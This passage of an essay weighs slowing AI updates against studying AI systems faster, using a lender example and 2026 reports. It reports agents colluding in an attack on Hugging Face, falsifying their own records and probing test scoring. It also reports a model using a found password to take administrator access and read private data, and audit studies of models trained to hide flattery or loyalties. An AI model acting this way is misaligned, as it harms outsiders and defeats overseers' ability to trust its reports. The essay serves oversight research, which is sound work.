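Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the model it starts in January could incorporate six more weeks of improvements to training methods than one started in November. That would repeat the lender's problem with quarterly releases, where waiting makes the next change larger. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on later stages of training. METR's dates are consistent with that suspicion, since Model 4 finished training in September–October, but they don't confirm it. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

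Researchers also use small experiments to find out what a training method does before they use it on a huge model. A ban on all research would stop much of the work that helps people understand the next model. Mathur reports that Anthropic assesses the safety and monitorability of major new methods before adopting them. Anthropic has also reassigned some people who would otherwise be making models more capable. Still, this reply depends on those assessments leading Anthropic to reject or postpone some methods, and outsiders can't yet tell whether they do.

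Rivals may not wait for a developer that slows down. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards.

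The best remedy is a rule that applies to everyone and that outsiders can check. Amodei wants a law for that reason. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) calls for a pacing framework that developers negotiate together and independent third parties can verify, which developers could begin sooner. No such law or framework yet binds Google or a Chinese developer. But the lender's analysts don't need every developer to slow down, because they study only one system. A faster model elsewhere affects them only if the lender adopts it or brokers use it to negotiate with the lender's agents.

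A law would give officials a great deal of power, and they could misuse it or make mistakes. One critic, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules in their own favour.

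Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, worries about the opposite mistake, which is also possible under the same law. He supports risk reports but doubts that regulators could stop a determined company from meeting the requirement only on paper.

A waiting period is less exposed to these problems than most rules. Officials can check that 60 days have passed without understanding the model, and they can shorten the wait later if it is needlessly long. Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules and courts hold companies liable, so a single agency's mistake wouldn't remove every safeguard. Officials would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and companies would have an incentive to argue that theirs are not. Le Pogam's worry about incumbents also applies more to the thresholds, which take judgement to set, than to a fixed number of days.

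### The case for a long halt

Other critics think the plan is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic could lose control after six more generations of its models. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the disaster by 84 days. He calls this estimate generous because it assumes no progress during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the formula above would give 42 days. He wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals don't.

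Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano has also called for a pause, until alignment and security are in a much better state. Christiano, who in 2019 described a gradual loss of understanding, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

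Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that powerful AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He promises to stop if he ever concludes that they can't. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out. Mowshowitz also wants to know whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Such a pause would require limits on large training runs and a way for each country to check how the others use their AI chips, and governments may fail to agree on either.

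The disagreement is partly about what the time is for. Lifland wants enough time to be confident that superintelligent AI would be aligned, which is a much harder goal than explaining the models companies use today. But Amodei bet in 2025 that a reliable interpretability scan would take five to ten years to develop, which is closer to Lifland's timetable than to a wait of 14 or even 90 days. An international halt might provide those years, but the lender could keep retraining its two models every three weeks during the halt unless it also covered ordinary updates.

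## Can automated analysis keep pace instead?

The alternative to slowing changes to the system is to let its owners change it as fast as they like and use AI to study it faster. In the currency formula, faster study has the same effect as proportionally slower change. If AI cut the lender's ten-week pass to one week, its analysts' knowledge would be as current as if staff changed each part a tenth as often, without the lender having to give up any changes.

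### What AI can already study

The most routine job is labelling features. Researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, which finds features in one model much as a crosscoder does in two. The features come without names, so an AI model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "mentions of rent". A second model, given only the description and some new passages, predicts where the feature will be active. The closer its predictions are to the real activity, the higher the description scores.

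*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a current version of this test. The first model is given passages with strong and weak activity and describes them in one sentence. The second uses that description to distinguish up to 50 active passages from 50 random inactive ones, and then from a harder set in which a similar feature is active instead. The harder set matters because the description "mentions of rent" would easily distinguish the active passages from ones about football but might not distinguish them from ones about mortgages.

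A good score can hide errors. *DECODE* (2026) describes features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, where a different feature is active instead. The lender's "rent" feature might ignore rent paid to one landlord. Each feature looks sensible by itself, so testing features one at a time misses the problem. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two AI judges rated how coherent a small model's features were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.74. That agreement doesn't prove the ratings are right, because both judges can make the same mistake. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a suggestion to treat automated labels only as hypotheses.

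Labelling may soon take much less work. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a model to describe a feature directly, without first collecting passages. The model also worked on features from separately trained autoencoders and, with a small add-on, from other language models. A labelling tool that keeps working after retraining would spare the lender's analysts from building a new one every three weeks, though they would still need new labels.

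AI can also trace circuits. Automated methods find the components that matter for a task, and agents then design experiments to work out what each component does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns against grading such agents by whether they reproduce earlier human findings. An agent may, for example, have already read those findings. The paper proposes testing whether components can replace one another, which needs no expert opinion. Circuit tracing still takes a lot of computing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training the tools for one method on a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours on specialised chips.

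In an audit, an agent questions a model to find out whether it has some unwanted behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to some country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

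Tools that look inside the model helped less. Sparse autoencoders added little, and a method that steers the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools gave accurate clues when researchers tested them alone, but the agent used them too rarely or couldn't tell the clues from noise. Because the best tools show what a model does but not why, a lender that used such an agent would mostly get better at predicting what its model will do.

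These success rates are hard to carry over to real audits. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might do better, but the agent also had the advantages of knowing there was something to find and having ten guesses. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have, so an auditor may miss a behaviour because it barely appears. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that auditing "is starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques to keep up.

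### A thousand pages about one week in July

People need AI most when there are too many logs to read, as there were after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers could establish about the attack, mostly for 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, often many millions of tokens long.

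If each transcript were only a million tokens long, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The researchers had six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They wrote that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Those agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis. METR published its report on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the period it covered.

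In six days of work, the researchers reconstructed the order of events, described how the agents had divided up the work, and concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored. They say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI, but they are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

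The researchers had good reason for doubt. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had falsified parts of their own records found 96 cases but missed several others that the researchers came across. The estimated share of agents that had been interested in such tampering was at least 20% under a narrow definition and around 50% under looser ones.

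The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summarised a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. When the researchers had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the act sound too worrying. All the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

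Spot checks were difficult because a single message made little sense without a lot of context. They worked better for narrow questions. To test how complete their transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. The results indicated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But this kind of check can't be used to judge whether a summary of the agents' motives is fair.

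This investigation was easier than the lender's in one way, because the events were over and the records no longer changed. It also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. The lender would retrain its models at least once in that time.

### Fixing a failure and explaining it

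A developer may care more about stopping the behaviour than about fully explaining it, and AI is already good at stopping it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and received a score. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

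The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

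Agents did far worse when they had to answer an open question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six.

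The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and in one case they took a few failed attempts as evidence that no approach of that kind could work. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it listed the most damaging flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

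Both experiments relied mainly on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the results. Chen and colleagues' agents could use a score to see within an hour or so whether an idea had worked, while the agents in the other experiment had to decide what would count as an answer. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Still, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

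Finding out why the lender refuses seasonal workers is closer to the second kind of task. Suppose an automated researcher tries 150 ways of retraining the repayment model and finds one that ends the wrongful refusals. It is useful for the lender to know that this change stops the wrongful refusals, but the lender still doesn't know why the model refused these people, whether the cause is gone or only hidden, or what else has changed. Chen and colleagues tested for side effects on maths, general knowledge and following instructions, but accept that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure.

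One way to test whether people understand a failure is to show them the 150 methods before any are tried and ask which will work. Someone who knew the cause should do much better than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to make such forecasts, though mainly to reduce the need for long experiments. If the AI could forecast well but no person could, people could reliably repair the model but would understand it no better than before.

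People can read some of this knowledge. Before seeing any result, each agent had to write a short paper on its method and the reasons for it, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. The papers explain what each agent tried, but not necessarily what caused the failure. The project produced 1,601 methods, so one person spending 20 minutes on each paper would need about 13 working weeks to read them all. Each fix also retrains the model, so a lender that repaired its models this quickly would give its analysts more versions to study.

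### Where people become the bottleneck

An AI can write a summary in minutes, but somebody still has to check it and learn it well enough to use it. A report that nobody has read adds nothing to human understanding. Suppose the lender's ten-week pass consists of eight weeks of analysis and two weeks of people checking and absorbing the findings. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, it takes 0.8 weeks and the whole pass takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the analysis took no time, the pass would still take two weeks.

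The table shows how much of the analysts' knowledge would be current if each part changed once every 60 days on average, except in the fourth row, where each part changes every six days.

| What speeds up or slows down | Full pass | Knowledge that is current |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 weeks | 59% |
| Analysis is ten times faster | 2.8 weeks | 85% |
| Analysis is ten times faster, but checking takes twice as long | 4.8 weeks | 77% |
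| Analysis is ten times faster, and so are the updates | 2.8 weeks | 29% |
| Analysis and checking are both ten times faster | 1 week | 94% |

The second row strongly supports automation. The analysts would finish a pass just before the next retraining, and to reach 85% by slowing changes alone, staff would have to change each part only once every 214 days.

The third row covers the possibility that AI makes checking slower. METR found that its agents' reports were long, often hard to understand and poor at highlighting what mattered most. Automated analysis could also raise questions that the lender's analysts never had time to ask, and each answer would need checking too.

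The fourth row is the most worrying, because the lender's staff can use the same AI to make changes faster. If updates become more than about 3.6 times as frequent, the analysts will know less of the current system than they did before, despite the faster analysis. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, AI helped double code output while human review became less thorough.

People can save time by checking only a sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that experts review a random share of automated explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. Suppose AI labels 10,000 features of the lender's models and people check 500 labels at ten minutes each, which takes about two working weeks. If 50 are wrong, the overall error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The lender knows how far to trust the labels in general, but about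 950 wrong ones remain among the unchecked labels. If a single feature made the model refuse one broker's applicants, the sample would have only a 5% chance of including its label.

Sampling also assumes that experts recognise a mistake when they see one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research done by AI could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This would create false confidence, which is worse than knowing the problem is unsolved. Adding more checkers would not help much if they all missed the same errors.

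With automated analysis, the lender would rely on a second system it doesn't understand in order to understand the first. This matters less when people can check the second system's answers, and checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If 47 parts of the lender's system change in one night and refusals jump, an AI might search all the possible pairs and conclude that two of the changes together caused the jump. Without knowing how the AI found them, an analyst can undo those two changes in a saved copy, rerun last month's applications and see whether the extra refusals disappear. It would be harder for her to check that the model contains no hidden rule against one broker's applicants, or that a summary of a thousand negotiations left out nothing important. For claims like these, the lender would have to trust the AI or have people redo much of the analysis.

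## What do versioning, slowing and freezing cost?

Where the lender can't trust automated analysis, its own people have to do the work, which takes time. Saved versions, slower updates or a freeze can give them some of that time, but each has drawbacks that affect applicants as well as the lender. For instance, a thief can get hold of applicants' bank statements, or an outdated model can turn them down.

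### Keeping old versions and running them

In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of any it uses heavily itself from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this step "small and low-cost" but gave no figure.

Arithmetic supports that description. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing 20 such models costs $400 a month. A company that saved such a model every five hours, the fastest rate at which Cursor updates Composer, would have 1,752 copies after a year and by then pay about $35,000 a month to store them.

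Keeping old versions running costs much more. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them to the public grow roughly in line with the number it serves. Suppose one version needs eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each. Keeping it available all year costs about $210,000, and keeping ten versions costs ten times that. The company's own analysts don't need year-round availability, because they could start a saved copy, test it for 200 hours and switch it off for $4,800, but outsiders usually depend on public access. Anthropic lists the loss of research on past models among the drawbacks of retiring them. Its promise keeps open the option of bringing them back but doesn't commit the company to doing so.

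The lender would also have to keep the documents its agents read. At 3,000 loans a day, a year's records would include the bank statements of up to a million borrowers, and one breach could expose them all. Keeping a random 1% would cut the records to about 11,000 loans, which is plenty for studying common decisions but leaves very few examples of rare ones.

Thieves might also want the weights, and preventing theft was a main reason for Anthropic's delay in pretraining. Every saved copy of a powerful model needs similar protection, and every analyst who can open one is another person a thief could deceive or bribe. A thief could run the model without the company's safeguards, so much of the harm would fall on people who never did business with the company.

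### What a frozen system misses

A frozen model keeps making decisions from what it learned before the freeze. The lender's repayment model may have learned that warehouse workers in one town reliably repay, and it will go on approving them after the warehouse closes. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) found, using data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, that models tended to get worse the longer they went without retraining. Some worked well for a long time and then failed quickly, so a model that does well in the first month of a freeze could still do badly by the fourth.

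Updates don't always help, however. In *ContinualDrive*, the updated self-driving planners did worse than the one already in use, so freezing it would have produced better driving than updating it. The lender should compare a frozen system with what it would have achieved with its updates, some of which may have been mistakes.

A freeze also gives other people time to exploit the system. Brokers' agents could work out which offers the lender's agents always accept, and the lender's staff couldn't change the instructions to stop them.

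Unpatched security holes may be the most serious drawback. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, released a fix for a serious flaw. The American credit bureau Equifax failed to install it on one system, and about two months later attackers used the flaw to steal personal data on about 147 million people. Equifax had overlooked the fix, but a strict 120-day software freeze would have left the same hole open.

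The lender could exempt security fixes from its freeze. The analysts would need to check whether each fix affected their findings, but a breach would be much worse than that extra work. Anthropic's delay in pretraining left the company free to fix the 18,000 security issues it found in its internal systems, whereas a strict freeze of those systems would have forbidden the fixes.

The lender can keep lending while updates are frozen. But if the agents are doing harm and it has to close for 120 days, it would make 360,000 fewer loans. Some of those borrowers could go elsewhere, but those whom other lenders had already refused probably couldn't. A shutdown can also be very expensive for the company. In January 2020, about ten months before US regulators let the 737 MAX fly again, Boeing estimated its costs from the grounding at more than $18 billion.

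### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Nobody appears to have published a total cost for any of the 2026 pauses at Anthropic or OpenAI, but the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, gives a sense of scale. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). That is about $2.1 billion every six weeks.

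The six-week delay can't have wasted all of that, because Anthropic kept serving customers and doing smaller-scale research. But some of its contracts require it to pay for computing power even if it doesn't use it, as Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Any idle chips would have cost as much as busy ones. Anthropic hasn't said whether any were idle.

The delay also took up the time of the staff Anthropic moved to safety and security work. Amodei acknowledged that the smaller-scale research would make up some, but by no means all, of the lost progress, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

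Withholding releases could cost more. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its IPO filing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts that quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion, so those models earned at least $13 billion. Anthropic therefore has a lot to lose if its next model is late. But a delay in pretraining would not reduce sales until months later, when the model would have been released, so the loss may not appear in Anthropic's accounts until well into 2027.

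Anthropic had released most of its newest products on time. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay in training its latest model. That rise is hard to interpret, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

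Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June that year. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, in a post that Tech Trenches quotes. He did not estimate the loss in money.

Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and says it ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. Google must have trained Neon before anyone could know how the delay would affect competition. The effects would show up later, if Google or OpenAI released a model that Anthropic would otherwise have matched.

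By Amodei's figures, a six-week delay could erase half of a three-month lead over another leading American company, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

### Why waiting alone costs more

A company that waits sells its next model later. If its rivals don't wait, it may also lose customers and staff to whoever has the better model. Call the weekly cost of postponed sales B and the weekly cost of lost position P:

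Cost of waiting alone = weeks × (B + P)

Cost of waiting together = weeks × B

If B were $50 million and P were $150 million, waiting six weeks would cost the company $1.2 billion if it waited alone and $300 million if its rivals waited too. These sums are invented, but P could well be large for Anthropic. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue and many customers can cut their spending at any time. B would probably shrink as well if everyone waited, because customers who couldn't find a better model elsewhere would keep paying for the old one.

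A company that waits alone loses more than it would if other companies waited too, and the public benefits less. People get more time to study that company's models, but other companies keep releasing new ones.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of their understanding of the risks. The article says AI companies are unlikely to do the same, because "commercial rivals rarely hold back". Mowshowitz took Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thinks automating AI research is central to Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic has since announced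 a 14-day wait of its own, so it will accept some delay without its rivals, but it wants a law to impose the 60 to 90 days.

An agreement to wait together is also weak, because a company that secretly keeps going gains whatever advantage the others give up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Google would have to take Anthropic's word about both dates before risking a delay of its own. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem if every company let them confirm the dates.

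### The case that delay costs lives

If everyone waits together, no one falls behind, but people who would have benefited from better AI still lose out. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to weigh that loss for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building superintelligence to risky surgery. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes.

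In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives safely, he assumes that medicine can keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If it goes wrong, everybody dies at once. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

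That holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is this high mainly because the calculation assumes such long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

A second model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but 2.5% of people die each year. On Bostrom's assumptions, if the risk stands at 20%, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points. Very fast safety progress favours a short wait because the risk soon becomes low, and very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. The best wait is longest when progress is moderate, but Bostrom finds that in most cases it is no more than a few years.

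By the same arithmetic, a six-week delay needs to lower the risk by only about 0.2 points, which makes Anthropic's delay fairly easy to defend on Bostrom's own terms. About seven million people die in six weeks, but their deaths could be attributed to the delay only if it made superintelligence arrive six weeks later and an earlier arrival would have saved them.

For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom would move quickly until the technology exists and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could study the real system during the pause. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

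Bostrom's results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend heavily on his choice to count only people who are alive now. Including future generations could justify a much longer delay if the delay made extinction less likely. In a note introducing the paper online, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. One defence of his choice is that governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But most parents and grandparents care what happens after their own deaths, and a model of life expectancy doesn't account for that.

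Häggström calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and counts Bostrom's paper as an example. He wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals don't. He is 58 and writes about his own chances of reaching 65, so he isn't objecting only on behalf of future generations. People who share Bostrom's concern for the living can still reject his conclusion if they think the risk is very high and a delay would reduce it quickly.

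Bostrom's argument applies to slowing research on much more capable AI, so it has little bearing on the lender. Halving the lender's updates would make some applicants wait longer for a fairer or cheaper loan, which is a real harm, but a far smaller one than delaying a cure. Anyone who uses the argument against slower updates to a deployed system first has to show that those updates save lives.

### Who pays when nobody understands

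Changing quickly also causes harm, often to people outside the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during safety evaluations because an outside testing partner had left them connected to the internet. An early version of one model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then changed settings and accessed one person's private data.

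Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight, but the person whose data the model accessed gained nothing from the test and presumably had no say in it. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that future models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If that happened, many of the people affected would be strangers to the company.

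Companies do sometimes lose money because they don't understand their own systems. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because its staff didn't understand what their old code would do. At the lender, though, a wrongful refusal costs the firm a little interest, while the applicant may lose the car she needs to get to work. She could sue only if she found out the refusal was wrong and could prove it, which is hardest when nobody can explain the decision.

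As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This gives its directors a legal reason to consider harm to outsiders, whereas a lender without such a duty would mostly consider its own losses. The directors still have a lot of discretion in how they balance these interests.

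### An illustration: the lender's choice

The understaffed lender from earlier has a system of 60 parts, each of which changes once every 60 days on average, and its analysts need 120 days for a full pass. In this example, the lender tries each measure for 360 days. The sums of money are invented.

An ageing system costs the lender money in bad loans and missed good ones. The system's parts normally average about 60 days since staff last changed them. Suppose each day above that average costs the lender $500 a day. By the end of a 120-day freeze, the average is 180 days and the lender is losing $60,000 a day, or $20 per loan. The loss shrinks once staff resume their usual updates. If staff instead make half as many updates all year, the average climbs towards 120 days and the loss towards $30,000 a day. Studying saved copies doesn't age the live system, but storage, computing and security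 cost $400,000.

The table shows the average share of the analysts' knowledge that is current, first if each change to a part invalidates all findings about it, and then if 80% of the findings survive each change.

| Measure | Current, if no findings survive | Current, if 80% survive | Complete accounts of one version | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | None | None |
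| 120-day freeze | 59% | 88% | One, of the live version | $7.1 million |
| Half as many updates | 61% | 90% | None | $7.4 million |
| Studied copies | 22% | 71% | Three, each 120 days old when finished | $0.4 million |

In the first year, freezing and slowing updates give a lender about the same knowledge at about the same cost. In the second year, the lender that froze pays almost nothing more, but the share of its knowledge that is current falls back to 43%. The lender that halved its updates keeps 63% current and pays another $10.6 million. A freeze suits a lender that needs one complete account, perhaps for a regulator, while slower updates suit one that has to answer questions every week.

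Copies do worse than taking no measure if the lender only wants current knowledge, because the reports describe a version up to 240 days old. But copies give the lender complete accounts and a safe place to experiment, at about a twentieth of the price of a freeze.

Whether those accounts are good enough depends on carry-over, the share of findings that survive each change. If none survive, 14% of an account still fits the live system on the day the analysts finish it. If 80% survive, 67% fits, and if 95% survive, 90% fits. An account made during a freeze fits completely on the day it's finished, but costs $6.7 million more. A lender that must explain today's decisions may have to pay that if its carry-over is low, but the extra cost would be hard to justify at 95%. The lender can measure its carry-over before it decides.

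The comparison also depends on how much ageing costs the lender. In a calm year, ageing might cost a twentieth of what the table assumes, which would make the freeze slightly cheaper than the copies. In a recession, or if attackers found an unpatched hole, ageing could cost many times more than the table assumes. The lender has to decide whether to freeze before it knows which kind of year it will have.

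The table also leaves out applicants' losses. Suppose the agents wrongly refuse 50 seasonal workers a day, each refusal costs the worker $2,000, and the analysts can't reproduce the fault on a copy. If a freeze helped them find and fix the cause 90 days sooner, it would save the workers $9 million, more than the $7.1 million the freeze costs the lender. But the lender would get almost none of the savings, so it would have little financial reason to freeze unless a court or regulator made it pay for the refusals.
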